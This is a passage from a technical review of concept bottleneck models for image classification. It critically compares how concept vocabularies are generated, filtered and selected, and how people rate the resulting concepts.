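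Sparsity alone therefore doesn't establish that the listed concepts are visible or that the omitted ones are absent. A model can drop a visible concept that doesn't help the prediction. Sparsity also doesn't prevent leakage, because the choice of active concepts can identify the species, just as rounded scores can.

Precision also has limits. Annotators' mistakes and species lookup affect it, and it doesn't penalise a model for omitting most of what is visible.

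Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people 30 photographs each, with the active concepts and their contributions, and asked whether the model had classified the bird correctly. Answers ranged from −2 (almost surely wrong) to 2 (almost surely right), and a model's average measured how much people trusted it. Trust correlated strongly with Clarity (0.97) and precision (0.94), but less with sparsity (0.63). The reported p-values imply that only eight models were compared, which is too few to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

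The correlation between trust and the models' accuracy was −0.47, which could be due to chance with so few models. Average trust could also be high if explanations looked equally convincing for right and wrong predictions.

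## Generating and filtering candidate concepts

Gates and sparse weights act on concepts that a model already has, but some concepts cause problems however the model uses them. For example, a photograph can't show a bird's song, and "a large body" has no clear size threshold. People who build a concept vocabulary can exclude such concepts, usually by collecting a long list of candidates and then filtering it.

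### Sources of candidates

Experts chose the concepts for the first CBMs, such as the ten x-ray findings for knee arthritis and the 112 CUB attributes that Koh and colleagues kept. Experts know which features separate the classes, but their time is expensive and their lists can have gaps. Any vocabulary fixed in advance may also include concepts that the image encoder can't detect, such as spatial relationships, as Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations*.

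Knowledge graphs such as ConceptNet, which links everyday words to related ones, are a cheaper source of candidate concepts. ConceptNet works well only for common single words, so Oikarinen and colleagues had to split "great white shark" into "great", "white" and "shark" and look up each word. On four general datasets, a Label-free CBM with ConceptNet candidates was 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than one with GPT-3 candidates. On CUB, switching from GPT-3 to ConceptNet reduced accuracy from 74.31% to 2.19%, because ConceptNet has no related words for names like "groove-billed ani".

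Reference works cover more classes. Yang and colleagues tried WordNet definitions and Wikipedia sentences as sources of concepts for an ImageNet model. With all the training data, accuracy was within 0.1 points of what they got with GPT-3's text. However, the embeddings of the WordNet and Wikipedia phrases overlapped more with those of the class names than GPT-3's did, so the phrases tended to restate the class instead of describing it.

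A language model can write about almost any class. For LaBo, Yang and colleagues had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class's looks, colour, pattern and shape, at a cost of about $0.20 per class. A smaller language model then cut the sentences into phrases, such as "brown" and "white chest" from "The hen is brown and has a white chest".

Although the prompts ask only about appearance, some of the answers are not visual. One of the three highest-weighted concepts for the Barberton daisy is that it was "named after the city of barberton". Another wrongly gives the flower's scientific name as *Taraxacum officinale*, which is the dandelion. GPT-3 can also pick the wrong sense of a name, as when it described a bishop instead of the dahlia called "Bishop of Llandaff". Adding the word "flower" to the prompt reduces such errors.

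Sammani and colleagues use a list of 20,000 common English words instead of prompting for concepts. They delete class names, the words that make up those names, synonyms, broader categories and related species. This prevents circular explanations, but most of the remaining words are irrelevant to any given image.

### Three prompts

The Label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues uses three prompts for each class. They ask GPT-3 for:

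- the features that matter most for identifying the class
- the things that usually appear near it
- its superclasses, which are broader categories that include it

The researchers include two worked examples in each prompt, run each prompt twice, and combine the answers. For "scuba diver", the first prompt produces concepts such as "a wet suit" and "flippers".

The other two prompts add some overlap to the vocabulary. Things seen around an object are often missing from a given photograph of it, and a superclass such as "vehicle" applies to several classes. For CUB, the researchers used only the first prompt.

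### Five filters

For CIFAR-10, the prompts produced 177 candidates. Five filters, applied in order, reduced them to 142.

| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Deleted | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Class names | its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10 | "a plane" (airplane) |
| Duplicates | its similarity to another concept is above 0.9 | 10 | "the ocean" (the sea) |
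| CLIP response | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | 7 | "a mechanic" |
| Projection | its trained unit's similarity to CLIP is below 0.45 | 5 | "a coffee mug" |

The length filter removes some ambiguity, because long candidates often combine several features or include a condition such as "in some cases". Short, vague phrases still pass it.

The class-name filter removes concepts that are too similar to a class name, which stops explanations of the form "this is a cat because it is a cat". It measures similarity with both CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder. The filter doesn't prevent leakage. It isn't designed to remove concepts that classes share either, but on CIFAR-10 it deleted "vehicle" for being too close to "automobile" and "animal" for being too close to "dog", although four of the ten classes are vehicles and the other six are animals.

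The duplicate filter removes concepts that mean nearly the same thing as another, such as "4 wheels" and "four wheels". But it compares only the text, so it misses concepts that differ in meaning but whose scores rise and fall together, such as "muzzle" and "tail" when scored by CLIP. It can also keep the vaguer of two phrases. On CIFAR-10, it deleted "a large, muscular body" and kept "a large body".

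The CLIP filter is meant to remove concepts that never appear in the training images. A concept needs only five high-scoring images to pass, and the filter ignores its scores on all the others, so it does not address score overlap. CLIP scores have no natural cut-off for "absent", so the researchers chose one for each dataset: 0.25 for CIFAR, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365. The filter also makes mistakes, such as deleting "legs" from the CIFAR-10 vocabulary although the classes include deer and horses.

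The projection filter only compares each new unit with CLIP, so it keeps concepts that CLIP scores inaccurately. After all five filters, "a steering wheel" still had one of the largest weights for "automobile", although a steering wheel is hardly ever visible in photographs 32 pixels wide.

No filter checks whether people would agree that a concept is present.

### Eight candidates

The next table applies the filters to an invented list for a bird dataset, using the CUB cut-off of 0.26. A dash means an earlier filter deleted the concept or there is nothing to compare it with.

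| Candidate | Characters | Closest class name | Closest other concept | Top CLIP scores | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a crest | 7 | 0.55 | – | 0.29 | 0.63 | kept |
| a red bird with a crest and a thick beak | 40 | – | – | – | – | too long |
| a cardinal | 10 | 0.93 | – | – | – | class name |
| a head crest | 12 | 0.57 | 0.95 | – | – | duplicate |
| a loud whistle | 14 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.22 | – | weak CLIP response |
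| a notched tail | 14 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.38 | poor projection |
| a bird feeder | 13 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.71 | kept |
| a medium-sized body | 19 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.49 | kept |

Of the three candidates that remain, only "a crest" is clearly a feature of a bird. A feeder is not a feature of any species, but the label head may still use it if some species visit feeders more often than others. "A medium-sized body" is still ambiguous. The filters also removed "a notched tail", which a birdwatcher might have found more useful than the feeder or the body size.

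### What happens without the filters

In an appendix, Oikarinen and colleagues switched off one filter at a time.

| Filter switched off | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 concepts | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.26% | 142 | 71.89% | 4,380 |
| Length | 86.55% | 146 | 71.88% | 5,347 |
| Class names | 86.74% | 148 | 71.93% | 4,671 |
| Duplicates | 86.42% | 151 | 70.90% | 6,515 |
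| CLIP response | 86.41% | 147 | 71.92% | 4,478 |
| Projection | 86.33% | 147 | 71.88% | 4,462 |
| All five | 86.56% | 177 | not trained | 9,087 |

Removing filters hardly changes accuracy. The one larger drop, on ImageNet without the duplicate filter, comes from a model that the researchers could not make as sparse as the others. They could not train an ImageNet model without any filters because it needed too much memory.

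The filters are supposed to make explanations easier to read, not to raise accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the filters work. A comparison of the weights for "automobile" is better evidence, though it covers only one class. Without filters, the three largest weights belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", and the irrelevant concept "bed" has a small positive weight. With filters, the largest weights belong to wheels and a steering wheel.

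Text comparisons remove most of the concepts that are filtered out. On ImageNet, switching off the duplicate filter leaves 2,135 more concepts, while switching off either of the filters that use images leaves fewer than 100 more. A vocabulary that has passed all five filters has therefore had little testing against photographs.

### Removing non-visual concepts from medical images

Non-visual concepts are a particular problem in medicine, because a language model that describes a disease also mentions its causes and treatment. *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests for such concepts with a visual activation score, the standard deviation of a concept's CLIP scores on a set of unlabelled images.

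In an invented example, "dark brown centre" scores 0.18, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30 on four images, and "may need treatment" scores 0.21, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.23. The standard deviations are about 0.045 and 0.007. Like CLIP-QDA, the test does not require knowing which CLIP score means "absent".

Kim and colleagues added the visual activation score, multiplied by a weight, to the function that LaBo uses to select concepts, instead of deleting every concept below a threshold. They tested the change on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions in seven classes. They computed the score from HAM10000's own images for the third column of the table and from 10,000 ImageNet images for the fourth.

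| Labelled images per class | LaBo | With score, skin images | With score, ImageNet images | Classifier without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 53.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% |
| 2 | 44.9% | 45.4% | 46.2% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 47.4% | 50.3% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 46.1% | 56.8% | 49.0% |
| 16 | 58.5% | 61.4% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| All | 80.8% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 82.5% |

The score helps most with one labelled image per class and makes almost no difference with all the data. Kim and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that LaBo's own selection already tends to exclude non-visual concepts because they don't distinguish the classes, but that it needs labelled images to do so.

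The 16.7-point gain is probably due in large part to chance, because it rests on seven labelled images and the new model's accuracy falls by almost eight points when it gets seven more. About two thirds of HAM10000's images show ordinary moles, so a model that always predicted "mole" would beat every result in the table except those with all the data.

The lowest-scoring concepts, such as "considered to be low-risk", are clearly non-visual. But the five highest-scoring include "nose, ears, lips, and hands", which lists where lesions occur rather than what a close-up of a lesion shows. A large spread therefore means that CLIP responds differently to different images, but not that it responds to the named concept. The test also gives low scores to concepts that are plainly visible in every image, though this does little harm to classification because such concepts cannot separate the classes.

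### Finding patterns first and naming them afterwards

All these filters start with words and check whether a model can use them. Some newer methods start with patterns in a network's features and look for words that describe them. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its input from a long list of activations, most of which are zero. For an image embedding a, it computes

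z = max(0, Ea), â = Dz

where E and D are learned matrices. Training minimises ‖â − a‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …), so the activations in z have to reproduce the embedding while staying few and small. The method has four steps:

1. Compute CLIP embeddings for CC3M, a collection of about three million web images.
2. Train the autoencoder on them. With CLIP's ResNet-50, it turns 1,024 numbers into 8,192 activations.
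3. Name each activation. Its column in D is a direction in CLIP's space, and its name is whichever of the 20,000 most common English words has the closest text embedding.
4. Use the activations as concept scores and train a sparse linear label head for each new dataset.

An inactive pattern scores exactly zero, unlike an absent concept in a model that uses raw CLIP scores. This makes explanations shorter, but their quality is limited by how well the patterns are named.

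A pattern can get the wrong name because the word list lacks a better one. Rao and colleagues found two patterns named "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they added those phrases to the list, each pattern got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the patterns were named "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with famous bridges of the matching types. A reader who saw "lisbon" in an explanation would badly misunderstand what the pattern detects.

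Other names fail because CLIP has learned to associate the named concept with other things. A pattern named "plane" responds to a photograph of an airport terminal, for example, so a concept can get a high score when it is absent from the image. Some patterns have no consistent meaning, but the method still gives them the nearest word.

Discovery also depends on the images. Rao and colleagues found no patterns as specific as the parts of a bird. Gong and colleagues nevertheless report that this method identifies species in CUB with 68.4% accuracy. If they used similar patterns, the model must recognise most of the birds without using named body parts.

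On a set of scenes with 102 human-labelled attributes, the patterns matched the labels slightly less well than CLIP scores did, with a Jaccard index of 18.3% against 22.0%. Concepts found in the model's own features therefore don't necessarily match human judgement better.

### Checking a name against new images

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat each concept name as a hypothesis. They train a sparse autoencoder on the features of a classifier built for the task, so the patterns it finds are ones the classifier uses. They then show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a pattern, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group closely resemble the first, which encourages a specific name. They don't allow GPT-4.1 to use class names, and they merge names whose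 text similarity is above 0.98.

The concept score comes from a new layer rather than from the pattern's activation. GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images as showing the named concept or not, and the new layer learns from these labels. If a pattern named "striped fur" also responds to wicker baskets, the labels should teach the layer to ignore the baskets.

This correction may be incomplete, because GPT-4.1 is also given the 25 images that activate the pattern most while it labels the others. If several of those 25 show baskets, it may count baskets as examples of the concept. GPT-4.1 labels 25 small images at a time, which saves money, but De Santis and colleagues found this slightly less accurate than labelling them one by one.

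PCBM-ReD, the method of Gong and colleagues, uses the patterns only to collect candidates:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds patterns in CLIP's embeddings of the training images.
2. For each pattern, a vision-language model looks at the images with the highest activations. It first identifies the class and then lists the visual features that led to its answer.
3. A language model summarises these descriptions as short concepts.
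4. The language model rates each concept from 1 to 10 for being visible, distinguishing the classes and not relying on the background. In the paper's bird example, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. Concepts with low ratings drop out.
5. A selection step keeps concepts whose text embeddings can together reproduce the image embeddings.

The order of the questions in step 2 is a weakness, because a model that has just identified a gadwall may list what gadwalls usually look like, including parts that the photograph doesn't show. The concepts can also be too general. For example, "an animal with a black-tipped tail" is among the three largest contributions for both a rooster and a Tibetan terrier. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose models may lack the right vocabulary for skin lesions.

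Discovery can also miss concepts that a user wants. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 units on CLIP features of ImageNet images and named each unit from a fixed list of concepts. For two lists of ImageNet-related concepts, 27% and 45% of the entries were not assigned to any unit. Some of these concepts may be present under a synonym, but a larger autoencoder doesn't ensure that a particular concept will turn up.

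Kulkarni and colleagues also report that only 18.8% of the units are both interpretable and steerable. A unit counts as interpretable if its activations match its name better than average, and as steerable if activating it makes a vision-language model output a word closer to that name than average. Because the thresholds are averages over all units, many units had to fail. About 17% would pass both tests if the two properties were unrelated. The 18.8% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many units are good enough to use.

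### How people rate the concepts

Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate LaBo's concepts on 11 datasets. The workers rated the five concepts with the largest weights in each of 20 classes per dataset. Factuality is the share of ten images of the class that workers said the concept describes. Groundability is the same share for the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the concept. The workers also marked concepts that were not visual, made no sense or contained unknown words. The table compares LaBo with a version that picks concepts at random from GPT-3's candidates.

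| Measure | LaBo | Random choice of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Makes no sense | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Unknown words | 10.2% | 10.5% |

Workers judged few of the concepts to be non-visual, under a rule that required two of three to agree. But the average concept describes only about a quarter of the images in its class. Low factuality doesn't prove that a concept is false, because the feature may be hidden in a photograph or the worker may not recognise it. Some CIFAR images are also too blurred to judge.

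Low groundability is more worrying for anyone who reads concept scores. Even among the ten images that CLIP ranks highest for a concept, people accept only one or two as matches. Yang and colleagues suggest that LaBo's selection favours specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to recognise. On ImageNet, LaBo's concepts did better on both measures than concepts from WordNet or Wikipedia.

Two workers agreed in their ratings about 70% of the time. If this figure counts individual images, it is low, because two people who each picked a fifth of the images at random would agree on 68%. Careless answers probably explain part of the disagreement, since the figure includes answers that the researchers later discarded.

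Label-free CBM's concepts got much better ratings. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers the ten ImageNet images that most activated each of 4,505 concept units, and asked whether the concept's name matched the images. The average rating was 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 76% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Units of an ordinary network, named afterwards by an automatic method, averaged 3.65. Four of the paper's authors repeated the test without knowing which model a unit came from, and gave lower ratings, averaging 3.66 for Label-free CBM and 3.30 for the ordinary network.

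The results differ from LaBo's partly because the workers were asked a different question. A worker can agree that "a large vehicle" suits ten photographs overall even if two show only a dashboard, while Yang and colleagues asked about each image separately. Label-free CBM also limits concepts to 30 characters, and short concepts fit more images.

Rao and colleagues had 22 internally recruited people rate 15 of the autoencoder's units and nine of CLIP's original features, using 12 images that strongly activated each one. The raters found the autoencoder's units more consistent and better named. Units whose direction was far from any word's embedding were less consistent, so a large distance is a useful warning that the name may be wrong. Gong and colleagues asked 39 volunteers about explanations for individual images. The volunteers preferred PCBM-ReD's concepts to those that a language model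 wrote without seeing any images, and dropping the 1-to-10 rating step made the explanations worse.

The studies of Label-free CBM and of Rao and colleagues' patterns used only the images that activated the units most strongly, so they don't show what scores the units give when a concept is absent.

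## Selecting concepts for discrimination, coverage and size

Filters evaluate concepts one at a time, so the list that remains can still be long and repetitive. If a language model writes 500 sentences about each of 200 bird species, many of the resulting phrases describe the same feature, such as a red breast, and others fit half of the species. Selection methods instead look for a set of concepts that separate the classes without repeating each other, and some also try to keep the set small.

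### LaBo's selection function

Yang and colleagues select concepts for each class separately. Let S be the candidates for one class and C the k concepts to keep, where k is 50 by default. LaBo looks for the set C with the highest value of

F(C) = α · [sum of D(c) over all c in C] + β · [sum over all s in S of the highest φ(s, c) for any c in C]

The first sum measures discriminability and the second measures coverage. The weights α and β set their relative importance.

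To find D(c), LaBo averages the CLIP scores of concept c over the training images of each class. Dividing each average by the sum of all N averages gives shares p₁ to p_N, which add up to 1. Then

D(c) = p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_N log p_N

This is the negative of the entropy. It is 0 when one class has the whole share and −log N when all N classes have equal shares. A high value therefore means CLIP associates the concept with few classes.

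For coverage, φ is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of two concepts. Coverage is the sum of each candidate's similarity to the closest concept in C. Suppose the northern cardinal has three candidates, "red breast", "red feathers" and "pointed crest". In this invented example, the similarity is 0.9 between "red breast" and "red feathers", 0.5 between "red breast" and "pointed crest", and 0.6 between "red feathers" and "pointed crest". Keeping only "red feathers" gives a coverage of 0.9 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.5, the best for a single concept. Adding "pointed crest" raises this by 0.4. Adding "red breast" instead raises it by only 0.1, because "red feathers" already represents it well.

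"Red breast" would have been worth 2.4 as the first choice, so its value shrinks as the set grows. A function is submodular if a concept never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. Coverage is submodular, and each concept's discriminability counts the same in any set, so the whole function is submodular too.

This matters because there are about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 concepts from 500. LaBo uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds whichever concept raises F most. Suppose F starts at zero and never falls as the set grows. At each step, adding all k concepts of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best value. By submodularity, their joint gain is at most the sum of their separate gains, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 37%. The greedy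 set therefore reaches at least 63% of the best value.

LaBo's function doesn't quite meet the conditions, because D is never positive and adding a concept can lower F. Adding log N to every D fixes this without changing which concepts are chosen, because it raises the value of every set of k concepts by the same amount. The guarantee applies to F, not to the accuracy of the resulting classifier.

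A more serious weakness is that D(c) doesn't depend on which class LaBo is choosing concepts for. A phrase on the cardinal's list that CLIP associates mainly with crows gets as high a value as one that CLIP associates mainly with cardinals.

### What overlapping scores do to the entropy

The table gives D for three classes, using clean yes-or-no labels and the average ImageNet scores from Kazmierczak and colleagues' hallucination test. Those averages are 0.194 for a visible concept such as "tail" and 0.148 for an unrelated class.

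| Concept belongs to | Class averages | Shares | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| one class, clean labels | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| two classes, clean labels | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.693 |
| one class, CLIP scores | 0.194, 0.148, 0.148 | 0.396, 0.302, 0.302 | −1.090 |
| two classes, CLIP scores | 0.194, 0.194, 0.148 | 0.362, 0.362, 0.276 | −1.091 |
| all three equally | any equal values | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.099 |

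A concept that identifies one class rates far higher than one that fits all three when the labels are clean. Using CLIP scores instead shrinks this difference to less than 1% of its size, and a concept shared by two classes looks almost as good as one unique to a single class.

The cause is the offset that CLIP scores share. If the class averages have mean μ and a small standard deviation σ, D exceeds its minimum by about ½(σ/μ)². Subtracting 0.14 from all three averages in the third row would raise D from −1.090 to −0.696, although such a shift wouldn't change CLIP's training loss. In a model such as OpenCLIP, where scores average about zero, some shares could be negative, and their logarithms would be undefined.

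Selection needs only a ranking, so a narrow range of values is not necessarily a problem. The settings published for LaBo appear to multiply discriminability by at least 10 million and coverage by at most 15, which would make up for the narrow range. But no weight can correct how D ranks the concepts. Of two concepts that separate the classes by the same amount, the one with the lower average score gets the higher D, so the criterion favours phrases with low CLIP scores across the whole dataset.

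Averaging over a class also hides whether a concept is visible in the images. "Tail" would get nearly the same D even if none of the training photographs of cats showed a tail.

### How much the selection rule matters

Yang and colleagues compared their function with simpler rules. The table shows average test accuracy on 11 datasets with 50 concepts per class.

| Selection rule | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
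|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2% | 70.4% | 78.3% | 85.1% |
| Highest similarity to the class | 54.6% | 67.2% | 77.3% | 84.9% |
| Coverage only | 59.7% | 70.8% | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Discriminability only | 61.0% | 70.9% | 77.9% | 85.3% |
| Both | 63.0% | 71.9% | 79.1% | 85.7% |

Choosing the concepts most similar to the class works worse than choosing at random, probably because the most similar concepts include many versions of the same phrase, or phrases that fit every class. Selecting for both discriminability and coverage works best at every amount of training data, but its advantage over random choice falls from 3.8 points to 0.7 as the amount increases.

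The advantage with one image per class is somewhat overstated, because Yang and colleagues tuned α and β on a separate set of labelled images, while random choice has no such weights to tune. For CUB, that set contains ten images per species.

The number of concepts matters more than the selection rule. Reducing the concepts per class from 50 to one lowers average accuracy from 63.0% to 41.9% when training on one image per class, and from 85.7% to 79.0% when training on all the data. Most of the gain comes from the first few concepts. With all the data, five concepts per class reach 83.8% and ten reach 84.7%.

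Even so, LaBo's vocabularies are large. Fifty concepts for each of 200 species make 10,000. LaBo selects concepts for each species separately, so its coverage term does not stop it from choosing nearly identical phrases for two similar sparrows.

### Comparing a class with its closest rival

Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PriCBMs*, use a criterion that does depend on the class. Their model detects private information in photographs that people share online, such as clues to a person's identity or location. GPT-4o writes candidate concepts for each category, and the method then selects K of them:

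1. A sentence encoder embeds each candidate and a short description of each category, "A photo showing …".
2. Each candidate gets a margin, which is its similarity to its own category minus its highest similarity to any other category.
3. The method keeps the candidates with the largest margins, one and a half times as many as it needs.
4. K-means clustering divides these into K groups of similar concepts, and the method keeps the concept closest to the centre of each group.

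With the CLIP averages above, the margin for "tail" would be 0.046 for the cat and −0.046 for either of the other classes. Adding a constant to every similarity does not change the margin, so it avoids the main weakness of the entropy.

Selecting concepts by margin undervalues those that classes share. If a cardinal and a tanager both score 0.194 on "red breast", the concept has a margin of 0 for both, even though it distinguishes them from a crow. A vocabulary in which each concept identifies one class needs at least as many concepts as classes. A vocabulary of shared concepts can be much smaller, because combinations of a few concepts can distinguish many species.

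The margin also compares text only with text. PriCBMs scores the images with a different model, Long-CLIP, and the selection does not check whether Long-CLIP can recognise the chosen concepts. The clustering step can also do little to reduce repetition. If K is 10, it chooses 10 of 15 candidates, so if all 15 describe the same clue, the final 10 do too.

### Searching for a small set

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, a 2023 paper by An Yan and others, showed that 32 selected phrases can come close to the accuracy of about 10,000 on CUB. The method first learns a small number of directions in CLIP's embedding space that classify the training images well, with a penalty that keeps them close to the embeddings of real phrases. It then replaces each direction with the nearest phrase from a long list.

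A small vocabulary doesn't guarantee short explanations, because every class can use all 32 concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, limiting each to about five concepts per class. The 2023 method identified 3.6% of CUB's birds correctly, LaBo 42.0% and VLG-CBM 60.4%.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, let the size of the set depend on the task. Their method, AnyBottle, starts with thousands of unnamed patterns from a sparse autoencoder and a "teacher", an ordinary classifier that uses the same image features. It then adds concepts one at a time:

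1. Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far, plus a constant. The part left over is the residual, R.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the regions that influence the teacher but not the current concepts.
3. List the patterns that are active in those regions.
4. Add the pattern j with the highest score ‖cⱼ · R‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ contains its activations on all the images.
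5. Retrain the label head and repeat.

Suppose the residuals for one class on four images are 2, 2, −1 and −3. A pattern active only on the first two images, with activation 1, scores 4/√2, or about 2.8. One active only on the first image scores 2, and one equally active on all four scores 0. A pattern therefore scores higher when it explains several of the current mistakes at once.

The search also tracks explained variance, 1 − var(R)/var(teacher's outputs), to help decide when to stop, but not to choose the next pattern. The search ends when the label head is about as accurate as the teacher, when neither accuracy nor explained variance has improved for several rounds, when no useful candidate remains, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

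| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (everyday objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The number of classes poorly predicts how many concepts a task needs. Flowers-102 needs fewer than two per class, while the skin lesion dataset ISIC-7 needs 64. Stammer and colleagues attribute the large set to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher.

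When Stammer and colleagues replaced AnyBottle's whole selection mechanism with random choice, the average set grew from 145 to 231 concepts and the average gap to the teacher widened from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

After the search, AnyBottle trains its final label head to work with only the first few concepts discovered. During training, it switches off all concepts after a randomly chosen position. At test time, the model can add concepts one by one until it is confident enough. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

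The method also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises a bird by the water behind it, a water pattern reduces the residual, so the method adds it to the set. Naming, the last step, can go wrong too. An automatic method named one Imagenette pattern after a fuel nozzle, although some of the images that activated it appear to show chainsaw handles. With a few dozen concepts, a person can check every name, which is hardly possible with thousands.

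### Sufficient sets for single classes

*ReCBM* describes a search for a subset of concepts from which a model can reconstruct the rest. The model learns which concepts tend to occur together, imply each other or exclude each other. Given some concept values, it can use these relations to estimate the others.

To find a sufficient set, the method first ranks the concepts by the product of two averages over the validation images: how strongly the concept affects the score of the correct class, and how much the model relies on its direct prediction of the concept rather than an estimate from related concepts. The method then searches this ranking greedily. For each set it tries, it keeps the predicted values of the concepts in the set, resets all others to 0.5 and marks them as completely uncertain. The set is sufficient if the reconstructed values give at least the full model's concept F1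 and class accuracy on the validation images. The greedy search finds a compact set, but a smaller one may exist.

Some datasets have few or no redundant concepts. In a synthetic dataset with 12 concepts, a set used for all the classes has to include all 12. CUB has more redundancy, so a set shared by all species can leave out some concepts without lowering accuracy.

Sets for single classes can be much smaller. On CUB, the search found sufficient sets for 166 of the 200 species, averaging 8.4 of the 112 concepts. On a dataset of white blood cells, it found sets for all five classes, averaging 6.6 of the 24 concepts. The tests of these sets gave the model the true values of the selected concepts, so they don't measure how well it would do with its own predicted values.

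The test on CUB measured how well each set separated its species from all the others, and the average balanced accuracy was 97.4%. A score this high can still come with many false identifications, because balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on photographs of the species and on all other photographs. A set that recognised every photograph of its species and wrongly accepted 5.2% of the rest would score 97.4%. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species and 5,765 others, so such a set would make about 29 correct identifications and 300 false ones.

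The contents of the sets confirm that they don't describe the birds. The California gull's set contains only "white forehead", which fits many other birds. The scarlet tanager's set has 18 concepts, but none involves red, presumably because too few species are red for the 112 concepts to include it. Several of the 18, such as "duck-like shape" and "white nape", are useful only because the tanager lacks them. A set chosen for prediction can therefore consist largely of concepts that don't match the bird.

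### Ranked and random vocabularies

Shi and colleagues tested whether choosing concepts well can make up for having few of them. Their model, MM-CBM, computes concept scores for the image and for each class name, then predicts the class whose scores best match the image's, without an ordinary label head. To rank the concepts, they averaged each concept's positive scores over all the class names. They then retrained the model with the top-ranked concepts and with random subsets of the same size.

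| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy, ranked | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 50 | 38.6% | 10.9% |
| | 100 | 48.1% | 24.3% |
| | 200 | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| | 300 | 70.7% | 72.4% |
| | all 370 | 76.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 500 | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| | 1,000 | 77.5% | 74.6% |
| | 2,000 | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| | 3,000 | 80.9% | 81.5% |
| | all 4,751 | 81.7% | – |

On CUB, ranking beats random choice by 27.7 points with 50 concepts and 23.8 points with 100, but random choice does better with 200 and 300. ImageNet has the same pattern with much smaller differences. Shi and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between random subsets, so the small advantages of random choice may be due to chance.

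Coverage probably explains the reversal on CUB. It was measured as the share of photographs in which an object detector found at least one concept from the vocabulary. With 50 concepts, the ranked vocabulary covered 44.8% of photographs and the random one 22.6%. With 200 concepts, the random vocabulary covered slightly more, 85.4% against 82.9%. The ranking favors concepts that fit many class names, so once the common types of bird are covered, the next concepts it adds may help little with the unusual ones. LaBo's coverage term addresses a different problem, since it compares concepts with each other and not with images.

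The researchers also deleted low-ranked concepts from the full model without retraining it. Removing 2,751 of the 4,751 concepts didn't lower accuracy on ImageNet, but removing 70 of 370 on CUB lowered it from 76.5% to 68.4%. CUB's full vocabulary has fewer than two concepts per species, compared with almost five per class on ImageNet, so it has less redundancy.

### Separating classes or being easy to see

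The concepts that best separate similar classes are often hard to see. A red breast is visible from far away but doesn't distinguish a cardinal from a tanager. Beak shape does, but the beak may cover only a few pixels.

LaBo's human ratings suggest such a conflict. On CUB, the concepts LaBo selected had higher factuality than randomly chosen ones (28.0% against 23.1%) but lower groundability (15.6% against 23.1%), meaning that people judged fewer of a concept's highest-scoring photographs to match it. Randomly chosen concepts had higher groundability on nine of the ten datasets other than ImageNet, and the gap was largest for photographs of human actions (29.9% against 8.1%).

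Besides CLIP's trouble with specific phrases, the entropy may contribute to this, because it favours phrases that score low across the whole dataset. It also favours a phrase that CLIP treats as another name for the class, even if the phrase describes nothing visible.

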